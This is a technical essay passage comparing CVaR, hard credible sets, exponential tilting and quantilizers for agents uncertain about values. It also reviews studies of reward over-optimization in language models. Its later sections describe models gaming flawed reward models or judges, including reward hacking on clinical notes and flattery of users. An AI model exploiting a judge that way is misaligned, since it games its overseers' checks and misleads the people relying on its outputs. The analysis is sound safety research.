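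Shapiro and Li extend the negative result to a large class of coherent measures. Moving an arbitrarily small share of the probability to a sufficiently extreme loss can change any of these measures by any amount. Shapiro and Li want robustness, so they study measures outside the class, but they acknowledge that some authors consider this sensitivity an advantage.

The source of the extreme payoff determines which reading suits an agent with value hypotheses. A learned reward function may assign −60,000 to an unfamiliar situation because it extrapolates badly, in which case it is better to ignore the number, but the number may also be a correct warning. A credible set does not distinguish these cases, because it selects hypotheses by plausibility. If the badly extrapolating reward function is plausible, its mistake enters the score at full weight, whereas CVaR limits the weight to p_i/α.

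The argument for VaR also assumes that the choice of measure does not affect which plan the agent picks. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018) drop this assumption in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*. They suppose that an investor picks the position with the lowest risk under the best available model, and check whether its risk stays close to the calculated value if the true model is slightly different. VaR fails this test in all three problems they study. In the two problems that have a solution, an investor minimising VaR limits the loss in most cases and leaves it uncovered in the rest, so the loss jumps exactly at the quantile. Positions that minimise expected shortfall are generally robust. When the investor can trade freely and a best position exists, that position can be a complete hedge, which no error in the model affects.

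A VaR agent can behave like this investor by picking plans that fail under hypotheses whose total probability is just below α. At α = 0.05, it would still pick plan A if it assigned H3 a probability of 0.049. If the correct probability were 0.051, the plan's VaR would be −60 instead of 8. The CVaR agent would choose plan C, whose score does not depend on the probabilities.

### Errors in the posterior

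Suppose the correct probability of H3 is 0.5 instead of 0.02, and H1 and H2 share the other half in the same ratio as before. The expected payoffs are then −25.1 for plan A, 3.8 for plan B and 5 for plan C.

The agent has underestimated the probability of H3 by a factor of 25, so CVaR covers the error only if α is at most 1/25, or 0.04. At α = 0.04, plan A scores −26, a valid lower limit on its expected payoff. At α = 0.05, its score of −19.2 is too high. The agent still picks plan C, which is the best plan under the correct probabilities, but the scores are no longer guaranteed to be lower limits on expected payoff.

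A hard set that contains H3 protects fully against the error. Plan A's worst payoff of −60 remains a valid lower limit even if H3 is certain, because a plan's score under a hard set does not depend on the probabilities of the set's members. A set without H3 gives almost no protection. Plan A scores 8 under the 95 per cent set, which excludes H3, and that score is already too high if the correct probability of H3 is 0.027.

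Errors in the model of the demonstrator can easily make a hypothesis's probability wrong by a factor of five or ten. Suppose the three hypotheses started out equally probable and the agent reached its posterior by watching choices between two actions whose values differ by one point under every hypothesis. Then the log odds between any two hypotheses are proportional to k, the demonstrator's assumed reliability. If the true k is half the assumed value, H3 should have a probability of 0.10, and if it is a quarter, 0.20. CVaR at α = 0.05 covers both errors. But an error in k alone can't raise H3 above one third, so a correct probability of 0.5 would also require a wrong prior or some other fault.

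### When the reference distribution has a heavy tail

A continuous posterior may have no largest loss, unlike a list of three hypotheses. A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if the probability of a loss larger than x falls roughly as x^(−γ) for some positive γ, called the tail index. A smaller γ makes extreme losses more common. With a heavy tail, CVaR grows roughly as α^(−1/γ) as α shrinks. If γ is 3, for example, making α a thousand times smaller makes CVaR about ten times larger.

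Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, asks what happens if the distribution itself is also uncertain. The agent then takes the highest CVaR of the loss over all distributions within a fixed distance of its reference distribution, which here would be the posterior. The result depends heavily on the type of distance. For γ = 3, the approximate growth rates are as follows:

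| Distributions the opponent may use | Growth in CVaR of the loss when α is 1,000 times smaller |
|---|---|
| The reference distribution only | 10 times |
| Those within a fixed chi-squared distance | 100 times |
| Those within a fixed Wasserstein distance | 1,000 times |
| Those within a fixed KL distance | already infinite |

The chi-squared distance is based on the average squared change in relative weight. The Wasserstein distance used here measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. A Wasserstein radius of δ lets the opponent add δ/α to the loss across the whole tail, so a radius of 0.1 adds 100 at α = 0.001. The KL distance increases so little when tiny probabilities are raised that any radius above zero includes distributions with an infinite average loss.

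Limiting the factor of error, as CVaR does, has a much milder effect. If the posterior understates no probability by more than a factor of c, the worst CVaR at level α equals the ordinary CVaR at level α/c, because the factors 1/α and c multiply. With γ = 3 and c = 8, this about doubles the CVaR of the loss, however small α is.

Deo also shows that the reference distribution matters as much as the distance. In one example with γ = 3 and α = 0.01, a chi-squared set around a reference with the right tail gave 1.9 times the true CVaR. The same kind of set around a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance gave only 0.3 times the true value. Methods such as QVIRL approximate the posterior over rewards by a normal distribution. If the exact posterior has a heavy tail, a cautious rule applied to the approximation could still greatly underestimate the risk.

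Deo's own method estimates the tail from a level where data are plentiful, extends it outwards, and uses a distance that excludes tails heavier than the reference. In the same example, it gave a value 1.1 times the true CVaR. The method depends on estimating the tail correctly, but it still performed fairly well when Deo mixed in 10 per cent of data from another distribution. With 500 observations, its estimate was at least as high as the true CVaR in 87 to 93 per cent of runs.

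### When CVaR is infinite or depends on a few hypotheses

If the tail index is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) notes that the true CVaR is then infinite too. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) warns that expected shortfall then becomes hard to interpret as a financial reserve. An agent choosing between plans can't rank those with infinite average losses, because they all tie.

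Suppose hypothesis n has probability 1/2^n and a plan loses 2^n under it. Each hypothesis adds 1 to the average loss, so with infinitely many hypotheses the average is infinite, and so is the CVaR of the loss at every α. A hard set still gives the plan a finite score, but that score depends entirely on the coverage level the designer chooses. At 95 per cent coverage, the set contains the first five hypotheses and the score is −32. At 99 per cent, it contains the first seven and the score is −128.

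CVaR can be finite and still depend mostly on hypotheses the agent will never examine. If the loss under hypothesis n is 1.9^n instead of 2^n, the average loss is 19. At α = 1/32, the CVaR of the loss is about 470, and nearly half of this comes from hypotheses with a combined probability of about one in 500,000. Someone who disputes the agent's choice would then be arguing mainly about hypotheses that almost no evidence supports.

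Limits on the payoffs solve both problems. If every payoff lies between −M and M, hypotheses with a total probability of r can change a plan's CVaR by at most 2Mr/α. Cohen and Hutter assume such limits, and exponential tilting depends on them even more. But choosing the limit is a judgement about values, since a designer who sets M at 100 has decided that no hypothesis may assign a payoff below −100.

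### Hypotheses missing from the sample

Agents usually work with a finite sample from the posterior. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.001 is missing from 1,000 independent draws with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing, neither CVaR nor a hard set built from those draws can take it into account, and nothing in the sample indicates its absence. With 2,000 draws, the number used in BROIL's first experiments, the probability of missing it is about 14 per cent. About 3,000 draws are needed for a 95 per cent chance of including it.

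Even when the hypothesis appears in the sample, its weight depends on how many times it happens to be drawn. If a plan loses 6,000 under it and little under the others, the hypothesis should lower the plan's CVaR at α = 0.05 by about 120. With 1,000 draws, it has no effect on the estimate in 37 per cent of samples, lowers it by about 120 in another 37 per cent, and lowers it by about 240 or more in the remaining 26 per cent.

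Very small samples turn CVaR into a hard set with randomly chosen members. With 20 draws and α = 0.05, as in the rubbish-collecting task, a hypothesis as probable as H3 would be missing from 67 per cent of samples. In the other 33 per cent, the opponent could give it a weight of 1, although its correct cap is 0.4.

Deo notes that the number of draws needed for a given relative accuracy grows in proportion to 1/α. Extrapolating the tail from milder losses needs fewer draws, but works only if extreme losses continue the same pattern. The payoffs of 10 and 8 under H1 and H2, for example, give no reason to predict −60 under H3. An agent that can compute the relative probability of any hypothesis could instead search for hypotheses under which its favourite plan does badly, then check how probable they are.

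Statisticians have also developed estimates of CVaR that resist corrupted data. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024) reports a test in which changing three of 3,250 data points badly distorted the usual estimate but hardly moved the paper's proposed one. Such methods help if some samples are faulty. But a correctly sampled hypothesis that is rare and disastrous looks just like a corrupted data point, so these methods may discount it too.

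### Hypotheses with zero probability

A larger sample does not help if the modeller never included the hypothesis. Its posterior is then zero, so its weight under CVaR is capped at zero. A hard set also excludes it, because both the coverage rule and the fraction rule stop before they reach hypotheses with zero probability.

A Wasserstein limit can reach some of these hypotheses because it lets the opponent move probability to points that had none. Suppose each hypothesis is a list of rewards per step for different terrains, and the distance between two hypotheses is the total change in those rewards. If a plan spends ten steps on lava and fewer on any other terrain, a radius of 0.5 lets the opponent lower its average payoff by 5, even if every hypothesis on the list is neutral about lava. But this protects only against variations on what the modeller has described. If the description does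 not distinguish lava from dirt, the opponent cannot penalise lava separately.

A modeller could also reserve some probability for "none of the above" and assume that every plan would then lose a large amount L. With a reserve of 1 per cent, CVaR at α = 0.05 ranks the plans exactly as it would at α ≈ 0.040 without the reserve, whatever the size of L. A hard set either excludes the reserve or includes it, and if it includes it and L exceeds every other loss, every plan scores −L. The reserve usefully affects the choice only if some plan is exempt from the loss. One such plan is to hand control to a trusted mentor, as Ebtekar and Cohen's agent does when its prospects look bad enough.

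## What happens as optimization pressure grows

An agent that searches harder can push a promising plan further or find new plans that score higher. How well each rule works then depends on how fast the harm under an improbable hypothesis grows compared with the gain under the other hypotheses.

### A plan that the agent can push further

Suppose the agent can set the intensity s of a plan anywhere from 0 to a maximum that rises with the agent's abilities. The plan has value 5 + s under H1 and H2 and 5 − s² under H3, whose posterior is still 0.02. At s = 0, it is the cautious plan C.

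Over a hard set without H3, the worst payoff is 5 + s, so the agent chooses the maximum, whatever that is. Over a set with H3, the worst payoff is 5 − s², so the agent stays at 0. For CVaR with α above 0.02, the tail contains all of H3 and a share α − 0.02 of H1 and H2:

CVaR_α = 5 + [(α − 0.02) · s − 0.02 · s²] / α

This is highest at s = (α − 0.02)/0.04, which is 0.75 at α = 0.05 and 24.5 at α = 1, where CVaR is the posterior mean. The table shows the intensity each agent chooses as the maximum available intensity grows.

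| Rule | Maximum 1 | Maximum 10 | Maximum 100 | Maximum 1,000 | Payoff under H3 at maximum 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set without H3 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | −999,995 |
| Posterior mean | 1 | 10 | 24.5 | 24.5 | −595 |
| Exponential tilting, η = 0.1 | 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | −9.7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| Hard set with H3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Where the posterior-mean and CVaR agents stop depends on how much loss under H3 each accepts per point gained under both H1 and H2. Each point gained adds (α − 0.02)/α to CVaR, and each point lost under H3 subtracts 0.02/α. The agent therefore accepts a loss of up to (α − 0.02)/0.02 points under H3 per point gained, which is 1.5 points at α = 0.05 and 49 points for the posterior mean (α = 1). Since s² rises at a rate of 2s, a small step beyond s = 0.75 loses more than 1.5 points under H3 per point gained, so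 the CVaR agent stops there.

### Steady harm and limited harm

The CVaR agent stops only because each further step does more harm than the last. If the plan instead scores 5 − cs under H3, every step lowers that score by the same c points. The agent then chooses the maximum s whenever c is below (α − 0.02)/0.02. With α = 0.05, c = 1 and a maximum of 1,000, it picks s = 1,000, which has a CVaR of 205 and scores −995 under H3. An agent with a hard set that contains H3 would still choose s = 0.

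Exponential tilting does better than CVaR here. Its opponent puts more weight on H3 as the gap between the payoffs widens, so the exchange rate gets stricter as the plan becomes more extreme. Setting the slope of the tilted score to zero gives a stopping point of

s = ln(49/c) / (η · (1 + c))

or about 19.5 for c = 1 and η = 0.1, however much more is available. A fixed KL radius would not have this effect, because it limits the weight on H3 much as CVaR does.

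The protection can also fail when the harm is bounded. Suppose the loss under H3 is s² up to s = 10 and stays at 100 beyond that. For any s above 10, CVaR at α = 0.05 is then 0.6s − 35. The agent stays at s = 0.75, with a score of 5.2, until an intensity of about 67 becomes available. From then on it chooses the maximum available intensity. When it switches, the payoff under H3 drops from 4.4 to −95.

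Testing the agent at moderate ability would give no warning of this. Its search method also matters. CVaR falls to −29 at s = 10 before it rises again, so an agent that improves its plan in small steps would stay at 0.75, while one that compares all the intensities would jump as soon as a high enough one became available.

Limits on payoffs, which keep CVaR finite when losses have heavy tails, can therefore lead the CVaR agent to accept the plan. If every payoff lies between −100 and 100, the plan can lose at most 105 points under H3 and gain at most 95 under the others. The agent accepts this because it loses only about 1.1 points per point gained. Limiting gains more tightly than losses avoids this problem.

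### The guarantee for a partial member

The same exchange rate appears in the earlier guarantee for a partial member, a hypothesis with a posterior below α. With U_max for the plan's highest payoff under any hypothesis, the guarantee is

U_i ≥ U_max − (α/p_i) · (U_max − CVaR)

An agent that can always fall back on plan C never picks a plan with a CVaR below 5. At α = 0.05, this guarantees a payoff under H3 of at least 12.5 − 1.5 · U_max, where U_max is the plan's highest payoff under any hypothesis. This minimum is −2.5 when U_max is 10, −137.5 when it is 100, and about −1,490 when it is 1,000. The guarantee therefore weakens as the agent finds plans with higher payoffs, even though the agent's score never falls. No higher minimum holds in general, because a plan with linear harm at c = 1.5 meets this one exactly.

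A full member has a better guarantee. If H3 had a posterior of 0.05, the agent would never choose a plan that scores less than 5 under H3, however hard it searched.

A designer could preserve the guarantee for partial members by limiting how much gains count. If the agent treats every payoff above 10 as 10, the plan it chooses has a payoff of at least −2.5 under H3, however hard it searches. But the agent then has no reason to prefer a plan with a payoff of 1,000 under every hypothesis to one with a payoff of 10 under every hypothesis.

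### A trade-off ratio or a guaranteed share

Armstrong and Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, discussed whether uncertainty about values protects those values from a powerful optimizer. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski doubts that averaging over many imperfect utility functions is much safer than using one, because the average is also an imperfect function. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.

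Demski's main point is that a hypothesis's weight sets the ratio at which the agent trades it off against others, and does not reserve a share of the resources for it. An agent that gives even odds to the hypothesis that only paperclips have value and the hypothesis that only staples do has no reason to make half of each, and may fill the universe with whichever takes fewer resources to make. Demski concludes, on a first analysis, that the true utility function needs a weight above one half to guarantee that the agent gives it any consideration.

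Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates the threshold with a model of two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below 0. Resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the true value is x + y. Someone who starts at x = y = 3 and maximizes only the proxy, happiness, ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, so the true value drops from 6 to 4.25. Starting from x = y = 2, the same policy would raise the true value from 4 to 4.25, because there is less beauty to lose.

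Now suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.98 to the hypothesis that only happiness counts and 0.02 to the hypothesis that only beauty does. The results depend on the shape of the resource limit:

| Rule | Curved limit, 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 | Straight limit, x + y ≤ 6.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | x = 4.25, y = 0 | x = 6.64, y = 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | x = 3.58, y = 3.00 | x = 6.64, y = 0 |
| Maximin over both hypotheses | x = 3.32, y = 3.32 | x = 3.32, y = 3.32 |

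With a linear resource limit, Demski says, the averaging agent produces no beauty unless the probability p of the beauty hypothesis is above one half. The CVaR agent produces none unless p/α, the weight it can put on beauty, is above one half, which means p must exceed 0.025 when α is 0.05. Above that threshold, it splits the resources evenly. A hypothesis that is only partly in the set can therefore still get nothing if the trade-off is steep enough, though the ratio at which this happens is much more favorable to it than under averaging.

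Armstrong replied in a comment that the one-half threshold applies only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If utility falls steeply when some key variable is lost, the agent will preserve that variable. His 2018 *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* models this with an agent that divides a budget among 1,005 variables, each with diminishing returns. The agent knows that people value five specific variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. Some of the 1,000 are "stiff", meaning they take 40 times as much investment to raise.

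An agent that maximizes the expected average of the 105 important variables almost abandons the stiff ones. It behaves much more cautiously if it instead maximizes the expected value of the lowest of those 105. With 40 stiff variables, the probability that at least one of them is important is about 98.5 per cent, and the agent has to protect them all. So averaging over hypotheses can produce cautious behaviour if each hypothesis already includes the caution.

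In the intensity model, Armstrong is right that steep losses stop even an averaging agent, but the agent may stop late. With quadratic harm, it stops after losing 600 points under H3. With the much steeper loss exp(s) − 1, it stops at s = 3.9, after losing 48 points, while the CVaR agent with α = 0.05 stops at s = 0.4, after losing half a point. The loss also has to keep rising steeply to stop the averaging agent. If the loss is capped at 100 points, the agent always goes to the maximum intensity.

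Demski agreed that extra information of this kind can reduce the problem, but was reluctant to build on assumptions about resources. He thought it more promising that hypotheses with substantial weight tend to agree, because they all generalize from the same data. This agreement makes it hard to satisfy some of them while completely failing others, but he suspected it would not be enough. A hypothesis like H3 is difficult because it agrees with the others about ordinary plans but not about extreme ones.

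Armstrong set out the conditions for trusting an average more fully in a later post, *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019). The correct reward function must be among the hypotheses and must not have an unfairly low probability, and all the functions must be on a common scale and include any diminishing returns. He thinks the probability condition is the hardest to meet, because simple proxies tend to get more weight than complicated true values. If that condition fails, his second-best option is to force the agent to be fairer to the less probable functions. This is very close to what CVaR does, and it is a notable concession because Armstrong otherwise argues that any good reason for taking a minimum can be built into an average.

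### Limiting how sharply the agent selects

Demski also pointed to a different kind of safeguard, the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a distribution over plans that the designer trusts, such as the plans a person might choose. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. Since no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, any cost that is never negative satisfies

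average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average cost under the trusted distribution

A quantilizer faces the same kind of limit as the opponent in CVaR. The opponent can multiply a hypothesis's weight by at most 1/α to hurt the agent, and a quantilizer can multiply a plan's probability by at most 1/q to help itself. A quantilizer's average score is the average over the best fraction q of plans, just as CVaR is the average over the worst fraction α of the posterior.

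In the intensity model, suppose the intensities of trusted plans follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The loss s² under H3 then averages 2. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that does not take H3 into account picks an intensity of 3.3 on average and loses an average of 11.9 under H3, within the limit of 2/0.1 = 20. With q = 0.01, the averages are 5.6 and 32.4, and the limit is 200. Allowing intensities of 1,000 would barely change these averages, because trusted plans almost never reach them.

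The bound holds even for harms that no hypothesis describes, which neither CVaR nor a hard set can bound. But it requires that the trusted plans do little harm on average, and it becomes useless if only one plan in a million is good enough. It also weakens when an agent quantilizes each step of a long plan separately. With q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as it was before quantilizing.

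One proposal combines the two kinds of limit by letting the set of admitted utility functions depend on how sharply the agent selects. In the simplest version, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the designer knows that the agent's estimate of a plan's payoff is wrong by at most k on average over the trusted plans. The quantilizer bound then implies that the average error over the selected plans is at most k/q. The agent admits every utility function that satisfies this limit and chooses q to make the worst case over them as high as possible.

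With k = 0.001, an agent that picks from the top 10 per cent of plans must allow for an average error of 0.01. If it picks from the top 0.1 per cent, it must allow for an average error of 1, so the set includes utility functions under which every selected plan is worthless. Searching harder adds utility functions to the set, so the agent has no fixed boundary to exploit.

If the estimated payoffs of trusted plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q has an average estimate of 1 − q/2, and the worst case is

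1 − q/2 − k/q

which is highest at q = √(2k). For k = 0.01 this gives q = 0.14 and a guaranteed average payoff of 0.86. Selecting from the top 1 per cent instead would guarantee nothing. For k = 0.0001, the best q is 0.014 and the guarantee rises to 0.986. Demski likes this feature of quantilizers, that better knowledge of the utility function makes more optimization safe.

The full proposal measures the quality of the estimate by the probability density φ that the agent's beliefs give to each plan's true payoff. If −ln φ is at most B on average over the trusted plans, the set contains every utility function for which

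average of −ln φ over the selected plans + C ≤ (B + C)/q

The constant C keeps the cost from being negative, as the quantilizer bound requires. The best policy is then not always a quantilizer, since it may also avoid the highest-scoring plans if their estimates are too uncertain. In both versions, the designer needs a basis for setting B or k, such as test cases that resemble the trusted plans. Commercial pressure may also tempt the designer to allow slightly more selection than the evidence supports.

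### Language models under rising pressure

Developers of language models meet the same problem when they train a model against a learned reward model or an automated judge. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case. Before training, the model gives a bad answer with a small probability, such as one in a thousand, and the judge mistakenly scores bad answers above good ones. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(κ · score), where κ is the optimization pressure, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

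Suppose the judge gives 1 to bad answers and 0 to good ones, when bad answers really deserve −1. On the original model's answers the judge looks excellent, with an average error of only 0.002. To compare the rules, add an agent that gives a probability of 0.02 to the hypothesis that the judge is wrong about these answers. With α = 0.05, CVaR puts a weight of 0.4 on that hypothesis and scores a bad answer at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The share of bad answers after training is then:

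| Rule | Score of a bad answer | κ = 0 | κ = 5 | κ = 10 | κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1 | 0.1% | 13% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 96% |
| Hard set with both hypotheses | −1 | 0.1% | under 0.001% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |

This is again the case of linear harm. With CVaR, the agent withstands five times as much optimization pressure, but it still eventually fails. A hard set prevents the failure if it includes the right hypothesis, and otherwise does no better than the judge alone.

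Experimenters usually measure such failures with a larger "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgement. They train against a smaller proxy and check whether the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained several proxies and compared three ways to combine their scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. As Hahami and colleagues report, the last two, more cautious rules reduced the failures, but other researchers soon found that models in an ensemble can make the same errors.

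*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the minimum with the variance penalty more recently, with less encouraging results. It used ensembles of four reward models and repeated the test with proxies of three sizes. It reports that both rules reduced overestimation on familiar kinds of answer but failed on unfamiliar ones, where all four models could overestimate the reward at once. Unfamiliar answers became more common as training went on. A proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons when the answer used only words that the preference data supported in that context, but on only 58.1 per cent for other answers, where chance would give 50 per cent.

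Dai and colleagues got the highest gold scores by assigning the lowest possible value to every unsupported word choice and leaving the other values unchanged. Their method also uses a hard boundary, but it limits which answers the model may give rather than which hypotheses are considered.

Uncertainty penalties do well in some other tests. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model write up to 512 answers to each question and chose the one with the highest score. This method can make an answer at most 512 times as likely as before, so it obeys the quantilizer bound with q = 1/512. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers and used its prediction error as a penalty, since the error tends to be large for unusual answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples and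 at 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. On the two harder benchmarks, the agent did best by ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer. The penalty therefore seems to work mainly by keeping the agent's choice close to familiar answers, as a quantilizer does, and we may learn little from it about how to weigh competing accounts of what is good. Yu and colleagues' main comparison did not include a rule that takes the minimum over several reward models.

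The strength of such a penalty needs tuning. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), training with a penalty weight of 0 gave about the same results as an ordinary reward model, and a weight of 10 worked best. At 50, the model no longer learned a stable policy.

Maximizing the worst-case payoff over a set of reward functions can give worse results than using no set at all. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider every reward function whose scores for the answers to a prompt differ from the learned scores by at most δ in total. Maximizing the worst payoff over this set reached a peak gold score of 0.79, while PPO and GRPO, two standard training methods that use no such set, reached 1.20 and 1.27. The best method reached 1.43. It used the same kind of set but minimized the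 largest regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's payoff and that of the best policy under the same reward function.

For example, suppose three answers have learned scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 0.5. The agent that maximizes its worst payoff gives the first two answers equal probability, because the opponent will attack whichever is more probable. The agent that minimizes its worst regret gives them 70 and 30 per cent, so it still uses the first answer's higher score. Both agents use the same hard set, so the difference between the agents' scores suggests that the choice of worst-case quantity, here payoff or regret, can matter as much as the set. The difference is not evidence against hard boundaries as such.

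In the winning method, δ also grows as the trained model drifts from the original. Wang and colleagues reason that a reward model becomes less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. Their set therefore widens as optimization proceeds, much as in the quantilizer-based proposal, but the rate of widening is tuned and is not a proven bound.

### Why a few reward models are a poor substitute for a posterior

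None of these experiments compares CVaR with a hard set drawn from the same posterior. The tests that take a minimum over reward models come closest, but they use ensembles of four or five models, which differ from a posterior in ways that affect both rules.

The models in an ensemble usually learn from much the same data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of four models overrates one answer in ten. The lowest of their scores is too high only when all four overrate the same answer. If their errors are independent, that happens for one answer in 10,000, so a search through 100 answers has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one, and a search through 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance. If their errors coincide completely, a search through 100 answers is almost certain to find one. A posterior built from the same data could still contain a hypothesis that rates unfamiliar answers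 differently, because the data don't rule it out, but training four similar networks may never produce that hypothesis.

A small ensemble is also likely to miss improbable hypotheses. With four independent draws from the posterior, there is a 92 per cent chance of missing a hypothesis as improbable as H3. CVaR at α = 0.05 would then equal the lowest value under any of the four sampled hypotheses.

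Estimates of disagreement are unreliable at this size too. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71 per cent. They also show that a variance penalty can push the combined score below every individual model's score. If eight models score an answer at 1 and two score it at −1, the average is 0.6 and the estimated variance is 0.71, so a penalty weight above 2.25 pushes the combined score below −1. No reweighting of the ten models, including exponential tilting, can produce a score below −1.

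The minimum has a related fault because the agent usually takes it separately for each answer. Suppose one model scores the answers to two questions at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. The minimum is 0 for both questions, even though each model gives the pair a total of 1. With a hard set of value hypotheses, the agent would score the whole plan under one hypothesis at a time, and the worst total would be 1.

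Better evidence about the answers that training will favour would help either rule. Dandapanthula and colleagues compare ways to choose which answers experts should label. Suppose the original model can give 1,000 different bad answers, with a combined probability of one in a thousand. If experts label fewer than about 1.8 million answers sampled from that model, the paper's theorem implies at least a 95 per cent chance that about a dozen or more bad answers remain uncorrected. Under enough optimization pressure, these come to dominate the model's output.

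One method starts from a set of reward functions close to the judge. For each answer, it finds the highest probability that a model would give that answer after training on any function in the set. It then samples answers in proportion to these probabilities. About 20,000 labels chosen this way are enough to correct every bad answer with a probability of 95 per cent. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on flattery of users, labels chosen by this method reduced reward hacking, while labels on the original model's answers did not.
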